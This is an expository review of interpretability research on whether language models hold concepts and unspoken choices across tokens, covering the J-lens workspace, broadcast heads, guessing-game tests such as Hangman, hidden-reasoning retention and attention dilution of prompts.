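Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much the J-space can contain at once by rebuilding activations from J-lens vectors. They added one vector at a time until the next improved the match by less than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25 vectors. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), accordingly puts the capacity at a few dozen concepts.

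That figure counts related words separately. After a model read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". To count separate ideas, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a list word as active if it ranked in the top 25 in any middle layer.

In a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were active at any comma, and that number stayed the same as the list grew. Only one or two were active in any single layer, and the total was higher because different layers represented different words.

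When the words all came from one category, nearly the whole list was active after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model could not have been remembering those unread words, so the active concept must have been the category, which the lens shows as many of its member words.

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary invited by Anthropic, had made a similar point about the 25 vectors. Human working memory typically holds three or four items, and Dehaene and Naccache suspected that Claude's higher figure came partly from redundant words for the same object or scene. They suggested that a single "state of mind" may describe the contents better than dozens of separate items.

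### Displaced by new content

The word lists also give the best evidence of what removes a concept from the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 80-word lists in four blocks of 20, each from a different category. A category became active at the start of its block, stayed active throughout, and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. In a shorter list of eight animals followed by eight colours, colour words dominated the lens after just one colour.

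Gurnee and colleagues conclude that new content displaces the old, and for individual words this is convincing. An animal read in the middle of a block of animals is typically still active five words later, because the model is still reading animals. An animal read at the end of the block is typically gone five words later, because those words came from a new category. If words faded with time, measured in tokens, both animals would last equally long.

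The category as a whole might instead fade within a few words unless something renews it. Each new animal would renew "animals", so the category would still last through its own block and vanish soon after the next one began. To distinguish the two explanations, one could follow the animals with filler that suggests no category. If "animals" stayed active through the filler, only new content could be clearing it.

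Still, how long a word in the lists stays active depends on what comes after it, whereas inputs to the toy recurrent network faded at a fixed rate.

Displacing concepts from the workspace also doesn't delete any stored information. The keys and values for the animals are still in the cache after the colours begin, and attention can still reach them. A forgetting policy, by contrast, would have to govern the stored information.

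### Heads that relay concepts between tokens

A concept at one position can influence the workspace at another only if attention moves it there. Gurnee and colleagues used only the model's weights to look for attention heads that specialise in this. They scored each head on how strongly it amplifies J-lens vectors and how faithfully it copies them, so that "spider" comes out resembling "spider" rather than another word. They called the top 1% of heads in the middle layers "broadcast heads". No comparable set stood out when they repeated the search with other kinds of vector, including randomly rotated J-lens vectors.

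They then switched these heads off and compared the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers:

| Measure | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens words that remained, in the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the model's top next-token prediction changed | 5% | 2% |

Switching off the broadcast heads changed the active concepts much more than it changed the predicted next word. But even in the most affected layers, two-thirds of the top words remained. Other heads may also relay these concepts, or the model may form them again at each position from the surrounding words.

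The broadcast heads mattered much more when the model could not form the concept again from the text. In another experiment, the researchers added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" throughout a user's message, then asked the model what thought it had detected. They did not add the vector during the reply, so the concept could reach the answer only through keys and values, as in the cache-injection experiments of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. With all heads on, the model reported the right concept at a rate of 0.54. Switching off the broadcast heads reduced the rate to 0.09, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

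This is good evidence that workspace contents at one step can affect the workspace at later steps, and that a small group of heads relays much of the information. The model also wrote "lightning" only where the answer needed it, not as soon as its reply began.

### Associations across a gap

Dehaene and Naccache proposed a more direct test of duration, based on trace conditioning. In conditioning, an animal or a person learns that one stimulus predicts another. People can learn the connection without being aware of it if the two stimuli overlap in time, but learning requires awareness if there is a gap of a second or two between them. Dehaene and Naccache take this to mean that learning across a delay requires keeping the first stimulus active in the workspace.

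Jack Lindsey, who supervised the Anthropic research, suggested a version for language models. The first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, the model could still complete the pair without the J-space when the two words were adjacent, but removing the J-space made it worse at longer gaps.

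Dehaene and Naccache give no figures for this experiment, and it supports their idea less directly than the human version does. "Violin" remains in the cache throughout, so the model doesn't need to keep it active to use it later. Removing the J-space could impair the last step, where the model has to find "violin" among the distractors and recall what goes with it. When the pair is adjacent, the model might only need to predict the second word from the first. Removing the J-space only at the distracting words would be more informative. If the model then failed, it would suggest that the concept has to stay active during the gap, or at least that some information about it has to pass through those positions.

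### Attention instead of maintenance

Gurnee and colleagues think that a language model's workspace doesn't need to maintain its contents, because attention can retrieve internal vectors from any earlier position, as long as an earlier layer computed them. They compare this to "activity-silent" theories of working memory, in which the brain stores an item in temporary changes to its synapses and reactivates it when a cue arrives. They expect the workspace's contents to change more abruptly from token to token than human thoughts do from moment to moment.

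None of their experiments tests this view directly, but it fits the results on word lists and on holding two things in mind. It also fits the limit on depth. If each token passed a concept on to the next, the concept would move up at least one layer each time, so it would leave the middle band after at most as many tokens as the band has layers. Reading the concept from the position where it first appeared takes only one layer, however far back that is. A category that lasts through 20 words and the commas between them is therefore more likely to depend on repeated retrieval, and on the new words themselves, than on an unbroken chain from token to token.

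Recurrent loops sustain the workspace in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache consider the near-absence of such self-driven activity in Transformers a key difference. A Transformer computes only when it has a token to process, so it has nothing like the spontaneous activity of a resting brain, which changes in sleep and under anaesthesia. It also has no lasting memory of particular episodes, since a conversation doesn't change its weights.

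They describe two partial substitutes. One is depth, because successive layers can carry out successive steps of a thought. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21, then 42, then 49 first at successively deeper layers. The other is generating tokens. As long as a model keeps writing, each step can draw on the steps before it, which forms a kind of loop.

A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if writing and rereading text counts as part of the workspace's processing, that processing can continue indefinitely, but it must pass through a very narrow channel at every token. People, by contrast, can keep a thought going without putting it into words.

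### Testing what a workspace computes

Evidence that a model has a shared set of concepts, or even depends on it, doesn't show how the model uses those concepts. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, describe a test for this. In their example, a network has two modules. One stores who is holding each object, and the other stores where each person is. The network needs both to answer "Where is the football?" The first module could send the holder's name, and the second would look up that person's location in its own memory. Or the message could already contain the location, and the second module would only pass it on.

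Cutting the connection would ruin the answer either way. He and Wu instead replace the message with one from a different situation, chosen so that each possibility predicts a different answer:

| | Who has the football | Where that person is |
|---|---|---|
| Original situation | Jeff | Room (Bill is in the hospital) |
| Situation the new message comes from | Bill | Kitchen |

If the second module does not use the message, the answer remains "room". If it only passes on a finished answer, the network outputs "kitchen". If it combines the name "Bill" with its own information about where people are, the network outputs "hospital".

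They tried this on AFGW, a language model of 6.9 million parameters whose modules can communicate only through a learned workspace. The replaced message produced the combined answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. But two other models with the same architecture, differing only in their training data, gave opposite results. One combined information in all 512 cases, and the other passed on the finished answer in 511. Neither accuracy nor ablation distinguished between them. In another design, the modules hardly used their workspace, and blocking everything they received from it still left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct.

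He and Wu name the representations found by Gurnee and colleagues as a natural next target, so this test has yet to be run on the J-space. Some existing evidence points towards combination. A single edit from "France" to "China" produced three different correct answers, which a message containing one finished answer could not do. Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the vector for an intermediate concept such as "ant" already contained the answer "6". Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers still had to work out the answer.

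He and Wu's ablation results suggest that a model may use the J-space for a task even if it can do the task without it. They trained two models with a second route between the modules. Switching off the workspace made the models lose only 22 and 6 of 512 answers, but replacing its message changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined one.

The test of AFGW provides little evidence about how long concepts stay active, because that model resets its internal states at every token. He and Wu ran one experiment that spans steps in an ordinary Transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model wrote a name, then had to look it up in a table of codes in a later turn. Replacing the internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. So a later step combined a stored vector with other information, at least in a case where the researchers already knew where to look.

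### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector for each vocabulary token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. For example, "blackmail" appeared only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that handles longer words by averaging activations from passages that lead up to them, but it sometimes missed the intermediate steps and showed only the answer. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a list containing "Anna", "Ben", "sister" and "doctor" would not show whether Anna or Ben is the doctor.

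These gaps make it harder to measure how long a concept stays in the workspace. When a word disappears from the lens output, the concept may have left the workspace, or the model may now represent it in a form that no single token names. Numbers are a particular problem, since swapping number words had so little effect. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the workspace, or the vectors for number words don't match the ones it uses.

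The commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include a replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-space is clearly significant, whether or not it is analogous to a global workspace, and warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations devised after seeing the results.

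The J-lens may work differently in small models. *J-Space* applied it to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. But *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that, on one of its measures, the logit lens did better than the J-lens in all 11 layers tested. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference.

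The replication may have failed partly because of its measure. It measured the rank of the correct answer, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token, even in Sonnet. GPT-2 may also be too small. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, a smaller or less reliable one, or none. The replication probably did not fail because it used too few texts, since 10 were enough for the J-lens to outperform the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5.

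## Tests of whether a model keeps an unspoken choice

A guessing game can test whether a model keeps an unspoken choice using only the model's answers, unlike the J-lens, which is used to look for a concept inside the network. A user asks a language model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and the model replies that it has one. If a number persists from that reply into the next turn, the model's answers to all later questions must be consistent with that number.

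Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that chatbots don't make unspoken choices. Their example was twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. In their view, a model in the first role makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones and settles on an object only when it has to name one. A user can check this by asking for the object and then regenerating the reply. Shanahan and colleagues write that the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits the answers.

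Software can fork a conversation by copying it at any point and continuing each copy differently, which nobody can do with a human player. Regenerating a reply is a simple way to create a fork.

### Why the chances of "yes" must add up to one

Suppose a researcher makes ten copies of the conversation just after the model says it has a number, and asks each copy about a different one of the ten possible numbers. If the model has fixed a number and answers honestly, exactly one copy says yes. The number of yes answers is 1 for every conversation, so the average across conversations is also 1, even if the model picks a different number each time.

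The same result follows from the probabilities. Let $P(x)$ be the chance that the model has chosen $x$. It chose before the question, so the question cannot affect $P(x)$. The term $\mathbb{1}[x=i]$ is 1 when the number asked about is the chosen one and 0 otherwise:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{asked about } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{x=1}^{10} P(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x=i] = \sum_{x=1}^{10} P(x) = 1$$

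Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran this test on 17 models, with 200 trials for each of the ten questions. Seven models never said yes to any number, and four more had sums below 0.05. DeepSeek-R1 had a sum of 0.64. Only Llama-3.1-8B (0.98), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and Llama-3.1-405B (1.195) came near 1. Two other versions of GPT-4o had sums of 0.

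A sum near 0 shows that the model is not both keeping a fixed number and reporting it honestly. The model could still have a number and be denying every guess. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models judge whether a guess is likely to be right. Any one guess has a 10% chance of being right, so "no" is the safer answer.

A sum near 1 doesn't show that the model has a number, either. A model with nothing in mind that says yes to a tenth of all questions scores 10 × 0.1 = 1. Changing the range helps to expose such cases, because a fixed number gives a sum of 1 whatever the range. For the version of GPT-4o that scored 1.085, the sum changed a great deal:

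| Numbers to choose from | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of "yes" rates | 0 | 2.18 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 2.025 | 1.085 | 0.08 | 0 |

With three numbers, the model on average said yes to more than two of them.

The individual rates behind the 1.085 are also hard to reconcile with a stored number. The model said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. The instruction and the model's acknowledgement had the same wording in every trial, so the KV cache just before the question was also the same, apart from rounding. If it contained one number, the model should have said yes to that number every time and never to the others. The rates look more like a general bias toward 7, which people also show when they pick numbers. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raised the rate for 7 to 89.5%, so at low temperatures a bias can look like a commitment.

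### Asking for the choice after every turn

A researcher can also ask the model directly what it chose. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model answer another's yes/no questions about a secret target from a list of ten. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy for its target's position in the list. The original conversation continued without that question, so the model never saw its earlier answers about the position.

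GPT-4o changed its target on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and on 23% when they were named things such as animals. Most of the models changed target at least once in every game. The temperature was 0 for models answering without written reasoning, so random sampling does not explain their changes. Reasoning before each answer had mixed effects. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed target more often when it reasoned in the number game, but less often when it reasoned in the game with named things.

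Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with a penalty for moving away from the probabilities it gave when first asked for its target. Changes of target fell from 37% of turns to 14%, but 95% of games still contained at least one. A model could avoid this penalty either by storing its choice or by deriving the same choice again from the opening each time. The fine-tuned model's yes/no answers still contradicted one another in every game, according to the model that judged the transcripts.

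### Twenty questions until the first contradiction

Huang and colleagues also tested longer games, in which the model answered up to 250 questions about one secret object. The questions compared the object with others in volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The researchers kept a list of 60 objects and stopped the game when none of them fitted all the answers, as would happen if the model said its object was both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

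GPT-4o-mini reached its first contradiction after 41 questions on average and never completed a game. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed 13.5% of its games. According to Huang and colleagues, a player with a fixed object needs only one comparison per question, while a player without one has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones. They take the growing number of contradictions as a sign that the models have no fixed object.

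Their own control experiments make this much less clear. They gave GPT-4o extra information in the prompt, including the correct rankings of the objects and, at every step, the object itself:

| Information in the prompt | Average questions before a contradiction | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 13.5% |
| Rankings | 55 | 3% |
| The object, at every step | 68 | 21% |
| Both | 88 | 27.5% |

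GPT-4o failed in 79% of games even when it read the object's name before every answer and so didn't have to remember it. If mistakes were equally likely at every question, a contradiction rate of about 0.6% per question would leave 21% of games intact after 250 questions, and a rate of about 0.8% would leave 13.5%. By this measure, most of the contradictions come from faulty comparisons. The table therefore doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the hidden object is the main bottleneck.

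Completing a game wouldn't prove that the model had an object in mind either, since all its earlier answers are in the text and a good enough reasoner could always find an object that fits them.

### Hangman with forked conversations

A shorter game with a test at the end avoids much of this trouble. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had a model choose a secret word while a simple program guessed letters. After four turns, they forked the conversation and asked the model to reveal the word in one copy. In each of five other copies, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the revealed word or one of four alternatives that fitted the same clues. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the rest.

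They also tested a game with a practical use, in which a medical student questions a model that plays a patient with an undisclosed illness. For each game, they ran 50 conversations with each of four open-weight reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The ranges here cover all four models:

| What the model could read at each turn | Hangman passes | Diagnosis passes |
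|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Visible conversation and notes from existing memory software | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Visible conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Visible conversation and short private notes | 76–100% | 18–96% |

For the first row, the researchers deleted each turn's written reasoning before the next turn. The resulting Hangman scores are about what a model would get by answering each copy independently. For example, a model that says yes a fifth of the time would have a pass rate of 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8%. GPT-OSS-20B tended to deny every candidate, including the one it had revealed, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B often confirmed several different words in Hangman.

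Existing memory software helped little because it mostly recorded the visible conversation. In one game, the notes listed the letters the player had guessed but not the secret word.

The private notes were a block of text, typically under 100 tokens, that the player couldn't see. After each reply, a separate call to the model rewrote the notes using the reasoning from that turn, and the next turn's prompt included the new version. One set of notes listed the secret word ("puzzle"), the letters guessed and the lives left. With private notes, Qwen3-235B passed every Hangman test. Results were less reliable when the model had to decide when to update the notes.

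Qwen3-32B did poorly at the diagnosis game even with notes, apparently because it tended to reveal the illness during the conversation. GPT-OSS-120B passed 8–18% of Hangman tests without private information and 96–98% with notes, and forking the conversation after two, six or eight turns made little difference.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model limited to the visible conversation can play such games properly. If $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far and $x_t$ is the user's new message, such a model draws its reply from a distribution that depends on nothing else:

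$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The model has to meet two conditions. All its replies must fit one fixed secret, and the conversation must leave at least two secrets possible until the rules of the game settle the matter. A small example is enough to follow the proof:

1. The board shows a six-letter word beginning with P, so "planet" and "puzzle" are both possible.
2. The player asks whether the word contains an A. The correct reply is "yes" for "planet" and "no" for "puzzle".
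3. The conversation is the same whichever word is the secret, so the model's probability of saying "yes" is the same too.
4. That probability would have to be 1 for "planet" and 0 for "puzzle", which is impossible.

The third step assumes that the secret can vary while the conversation stays the same. That holds for a model that picks a word at random and then forgets it, but not for one that always plays "planet". Such a model can work out every reply from the conversation, the rules and a word fixed by its weights. All its replies fit one secret, and the player still can't rule out "puzzle" before asking about the A. The model therefore meets both conditions without any private memory, so the theorem as stated is false. The proof does show that a model limited to the conversation cannot keep its replies consistent with a secret drawn independently of it.

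The secret word can differ between games. A model could compute it from the exact wording of the opening, so that "Let's play Hangman" leads to "planet" and "Want to play Hangman?" leads to "puzzle". The model could also compute the word from its own acknowledgement, whose wording varies because software samples the tokens. Anyone with the weights could calculate the word from the text, but an ordinary player could not.

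Since a model can recompute its cache from the text, it could also re-derive any unwritten choice that an ordinary Transformer can make. One model might store "planet" during its acknowledgement and read it back later, while another might work it out again at every turn. Their answers could be identical in every fork of the conversation, so no guessing game can tell the two apart. Researchers would have to alter the cached vectors, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did.

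The Hangman models strongly favoured certain words, which could have helped them stay consistent. GPT-OSS-120B revealed "planet" most often and GPT-OSS-20B "python", and Baldelli and colleagues note that always taking the top-scoring token with a fixed prompt would produce a single secret. But a favourite helps only if it determines every answer. If the model denies that the word contains an A, "planet" no longer fits and it has to reveal a different word.

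A third game, from Huang and colleagues, unintentionally lets a model pass by choosing late. They asked models to think of four numbers, then duplicate, move and discard them in steps that guarantee the last remaining number equals one set aside earlier. They asked for both numbers only at the end. Without written reasoning, most models gave matching numbers less than 6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, succeeded in all 150 trials, but it could have picked its four numbers after the final question and carried out the whole routine then, without having stored anything beforehand.

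### Why forks of the same conversation disagree

An informal experiment in 2026 ran a version of the number game with a Mistral model and Claude Opus 4.6, with the temperature set to zero. Both models claimed to have chosen a number from 1 to 100. Mistral indicated in one continuation that its number was greater than fifty, and in another that it was fifty or less. Claude's answers were inconsistent in the same way. The experimenter concluded that the models had been role-playing when they claimed to have a number, but people who discussed the result proposed several other explanations.

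One possible explanation for failing these tests is that a model cannot pick at random without writing something, since the only random draw happens when software samples a token. That would explain why a model picks the same number in every conversation, but not why two copies of a conversation disagree. A model that always picked 37 would give the same answer in both copies and so pass a test of whether they agree.

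The choice might instead appear too late in the network. If the choice of 37 first appeared at layer 28 of 32 during the acknowledgement, only the top four layers could read it at later positions. Those layers might be able to output "37" but not work out whether 37 is greater than fifty. Models should then do well when asked simply to name their choice. Luo and colleagues found that models often changed their choice even then, which counts against this as a general explanation.

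The architecture allows a model to store a choice in a lower layer and read it back through attention. The cache-injection experiments show that models can sometimes retrieve a concept that no text mentions, but researchers inserted that concept. A model that can read a stored choice may still never make one itself.

Pretraining gives a model little reason to keep an unspoken choice. In text written by people, a player's secret number can't be known from the conversation so far. Suppose ten numbers are equally likely and another player asks whether the secret number is a particular one of them. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 10% has an average loss of 0.33 nats on the answer. A model that privately commits to 7, and is 99% sure of its answers as a result, has an average loss of 0.84 nats, because the writer usually had a different number in mind. Pretraining on such text therefore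 favours a model that keeps all the possibilities open. This fits the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues, and the fine-tuning experiment suggests that different training can at least reduce the changes. No published experiment shows how far such training could go.

### Hidden reasoning that services delete or keep

Models that reason in writing before they reply can write the number down where the user doesn't see it. Whether they can still read it at the next turn depends on the service. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues saw the effect of losing this reasoning in a word-guessing game with Google's Gemini 3. A summary of the model's reasoning showed that it had picked "GALAXY". When the user asked about the letter A, the next summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A.

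Deleted reasoning can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 failed in the informal experiment. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, notes that older Claude models do not allow temperature changes while written reasoning is on, so the run at temperature zero must have had no written reasoning to delete. But deletion explains most of the failures in the Hangman study, since keeping the reasoning raised the pass rate from at most 12% to at least 82%.

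The main services have since begun to keep more of this reasoning. These are the rules for developers who connect their own programs to the models:

| Models | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older Sonnet and Haiku models | Removed by default |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, Fable and Mythos | Kept by default if the program sends it back |
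| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Left out by default |
| GPT-5.6 | Included by default if available |
| Gemini 3 | Available if the program returns an encrypted record |

OpenAI also lets developers include earlier reasoning when they use GPT-6.1 Sol. For Gemini 3, Google's *Thought signatures* requires developers to return the record when the model calls certain outside tools, but only recommends it for ordinary text replies. A chat program could therefore omit the record during a game of Hangman without causing an error.

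A secret can disappear mid-game even when the service keeps the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning written by Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 wrote a secret word in its reasoning and a program then switched to Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5 would have to continue without the word. Switching back would make the word available again if the program had kept the full record. OpenAI has a similar restriction between model families.

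If a model passes with the help of earlier reasoning that stays in its context, its choice is unspoken only from the user's point of view. The model can read the word in that text, so the result is little evidence of whether it could have kept the word without writing it. The choice persists as written tokens, like the file locks in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment.

Testing for an unwritten choice has become harder with the newest commercial models. Developers can't turn off written reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic also no longer accepts temperature zero for its current models, though researchers can still compare the distribution of answers over many runs. None of the experiments described here tested a GPT-6 or Claude 5 model. Open-weight models suit this question better because researchers can prevent them from writing any reasoning, then examine or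 change the cache at the moment the model claims to have chosen.

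## How a standard Transformer loses information

A secret word can stop affecting a model's replies even when the model has written it down and can still read it. A standard Transformer keeps everything in its cache while the text fits in the context window, the most text the model can process at once. But new content can displace a concept from the workspace, and earlier tokens tend to get a smaller share of attention as the text grows. Information is deleted only when the text no longer fits and software drops the oldest part, or when the serving software removes cache entries to save memory.

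### A shrinking share of attention

Attention weights sum to 1, so every new token takes some weight from the others. In the simplest case, a head attends uniformly, giving each token the same weight. After a prompt of $P$ tokens and $t$ generated ones, the prompt's share is

$$\frac{P}{P+t}$$

In attention dilution, a prompt's share of attention falls as the model generates more tokens. If attention is spread evenly, a 100-token prompt gets all of it at the start, half after 100 generated tokens and a tenth after 900. The share falls because the designers chose a softmax, which divides a fixed total of attention among all tokens, not because any mechanism selects the prompt for removal.

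Trained heads rarely spread attention evenly, and a high score can offset dilution. If $n$ other tokens all have a score of 0, a token needs a score of $\ln n$ to keep half the attention. This required score rises slowly with the number of tokens, from 6.9 for 1,000 to 11.5 for 100,000. Training determines whether the model produces such scores.

A standard Transformer seems able to retrieve a simple fact from a long text. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked small open-weight models for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence around the statement. When the surrounding text consisted of statements in the same format, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. But most of that loss came from statements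 that gave the river a different code, and nothing in the text marked one code as correct. When the statements were only about other things, accuracy was 97% to 100% in texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

### How quickly a prompt fades

A model may be able to look up a fact on request without the fact influencing everything it writes. In October 2026, Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured this background influence. (The title refers to black holes, which keep almost no trace of the matter that formed them.)

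Xiang took pairs of prompts that differed in one word, in phrasing or in language, or that had nothing in common. Both prompts in a pair were followed by the same passages from Wikipedia articles. Any difference between the residual stream vectors at the same point in a passage therefore had to come from the prompt. The difference shrank roughly as a power of $t$, the number of tokens since the prompt:

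$$\text{difference} \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

Under uniform attention, the prompt's share of attention eventually falls with $\alpha = 1$. The measured exponents were lower. These are for the deepest layer measured in each model, over the first 1,000 to 2,000 tokens:

| Model | $\alpha$, random weights | $\alpha$, trained | Difference left after a tenfold increase in $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.36 | 0.66 | 44% untrained, 22% trained |
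| Pythia-1b | 0.33 | 0.58 | 47% untrained, 26% trained |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.58 | 66% untrained, 26% trained |

Training makes a prompt's influence fade faster. In an untrained network, tokens after the prompt absorb some of its content and pass it to later tokens. Beyond the first layer of untrained Pythia-160m, this relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the difference that remained late in the passage. Training weakened the relay within about a billion tokens.

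The rate depended little on how much the prompts differed. In trained Pythia-160m, the difference between two unrelated sentences faded about as fast as the effect of changing one word ($\alpha$ of 0.70 and 0.69).

These exponents slightly overstate the loss in trained models. They come from averaging over several passages, so a difference counts as fading if its direction starts to depend on the passage, even if it stays the same size. Measured by size alone, the difference faded more slowly, with $\alpha$ between 0.52 and 0.57 in the deeper layers of Pythia-160m. The prompts were also unrelated to the passages, so using them would have done little to improve the models' predictions.

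Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, used prompts that were relevant to the text. They had five models write 100 tokens of a poem, then recalculated each token's probability as if the prompt had asked for a rating of the poem instead. The effect of this change shrank over the course of the poem in all five models, but in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B it stayed larger than the effect of merely rewording the request.

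### A bound that applies only to very long texts

Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually vanish. If $\delta(t)$ is its size after the last of $L$ layers and $P$ is the length of the longer prompt,

$$\delta(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C$ depends on the network but not on $t$ or $P$. The right-hand side tends to zero because $t$ eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm.

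The proof starts from layer normalisation, which limits the size of the vectors that produce queries and keys. Attention scores therefore cannot exceed some constant $B$ in absolute value, so a head can give the prompt at most $Pe^{2B}/(P+t)$ of its attention. The prompt can also influence a later token indirectly, through the tokens in between. Each layer after the first allows one more indirect step, and each step adds at most one factor of $\ln t$ to the bound.

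The theorem covers models that normalise before each attention and MLP calculation and use softmax attention over the whole text. It also assumes that the vectors entering normalisation never get too close to zero. Xiang checked this assumption on sample texts but did not prove it. The theorem does not cover layers with sliding windows, linear attention or a recurrent state.

For trained models, the bound is too weak to matter in practice. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, the highest and lowest attention scores at a position typically differ by 17 or 18, so one token can get more than ten million times the weight of another. The bound becomes informative only when the text is much longer than the prompt's length multiplied by that ratio. For a 30-token prompt, the text would need hundreds of millions of tokens, but this model accepts at most 2,048. The theorem is compatible with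 the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely give different vectors, because the difference between vectors can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang added $\ln\frac{q+1}{P}$ to the score of nearly every prompt token in Pythia-160m, where $q$ is the current position. For a 100-token prompt, this multiplies a prompt token's weight by about 10 at position 1,000, before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1. In layer 11, $\alpha$ fell from 0.35 to 0.06 in the untrained model and from 0.65 to 0.25 in the trained one. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of tokens just after the prompt, and $\alpha$ in the trained model fell only to 0.53. A separate correction for each head stopped the fading in the trained model but more than doubled its perplexity.

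For the untrained model, this is good evidence that dilution causes the fading. The trained model's result is harder to interpret, because boosting attention to the prompt would preserve the prompt's influence whether dilution or something else, such as a learned preference for recent text, had reduced that attention. Either way, the prompt's content was still available. With a system prompt to answer only in French, a small Qwen model wrote 31% of its 2,048-token replies entirely in French. A milder version of the boost raised this to 94%.

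### "Conditional on the generated text"

Xiang concludes that the prompt's influence on the next token vanishes "conditional on the generated text", meaning when two prompts are compared with the same text following each. When a model writes freely, the prompt also affects that text. A French prompt tends to produce a French first sentence, which stays in the context and makes a French second sentence more likely. The reply can therefore remain in French long after the prompt's direct influence has faded.

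In a small test with three scenes, Xiang trained a classifier on short stretches of freely generated text. Around token 512, the classifier identified the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing. It could not detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. A model that restates its instructions or its secret word as it writes would carry them forward in the text, as it does the language.

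### Replacing the prompt's cache entries

If a prompt's direct influence fades, its cache entries should eventually become unnecessary. Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache* (May 2026), using four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They let a model write some number of tokens, then replaced the prompt's keys and values from a chosen layer upwards with either zeros or entries from a filler prompt. The filler prompt had the same length and chat formatting but repeated the letter "a" in place of the user's text.

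With its cache intact, Qwen3-4B solved 90% of a set of school maths problems. Replacing the prompt's cache entries in the top six of its 36 layers, before it had written anything, reduced accuracy to 88% with filler and 48% with zeros. When the replacement covered the top nine layers, the model had to write 25 tokens first to reach 87% with filler, and about 170 with zeros. The 170-token figure is weak evidence of when the model can do without the prompt, because half the answers were no longer than 147 tokens, so most were already complete by then.

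The filler result shows that the upper layers can do without the prompt's content, presumably because lower layers have already moved the information needed there to the current position. The content did matter in lower layers, where entries from an unrelated programming problem did more harm than filler.

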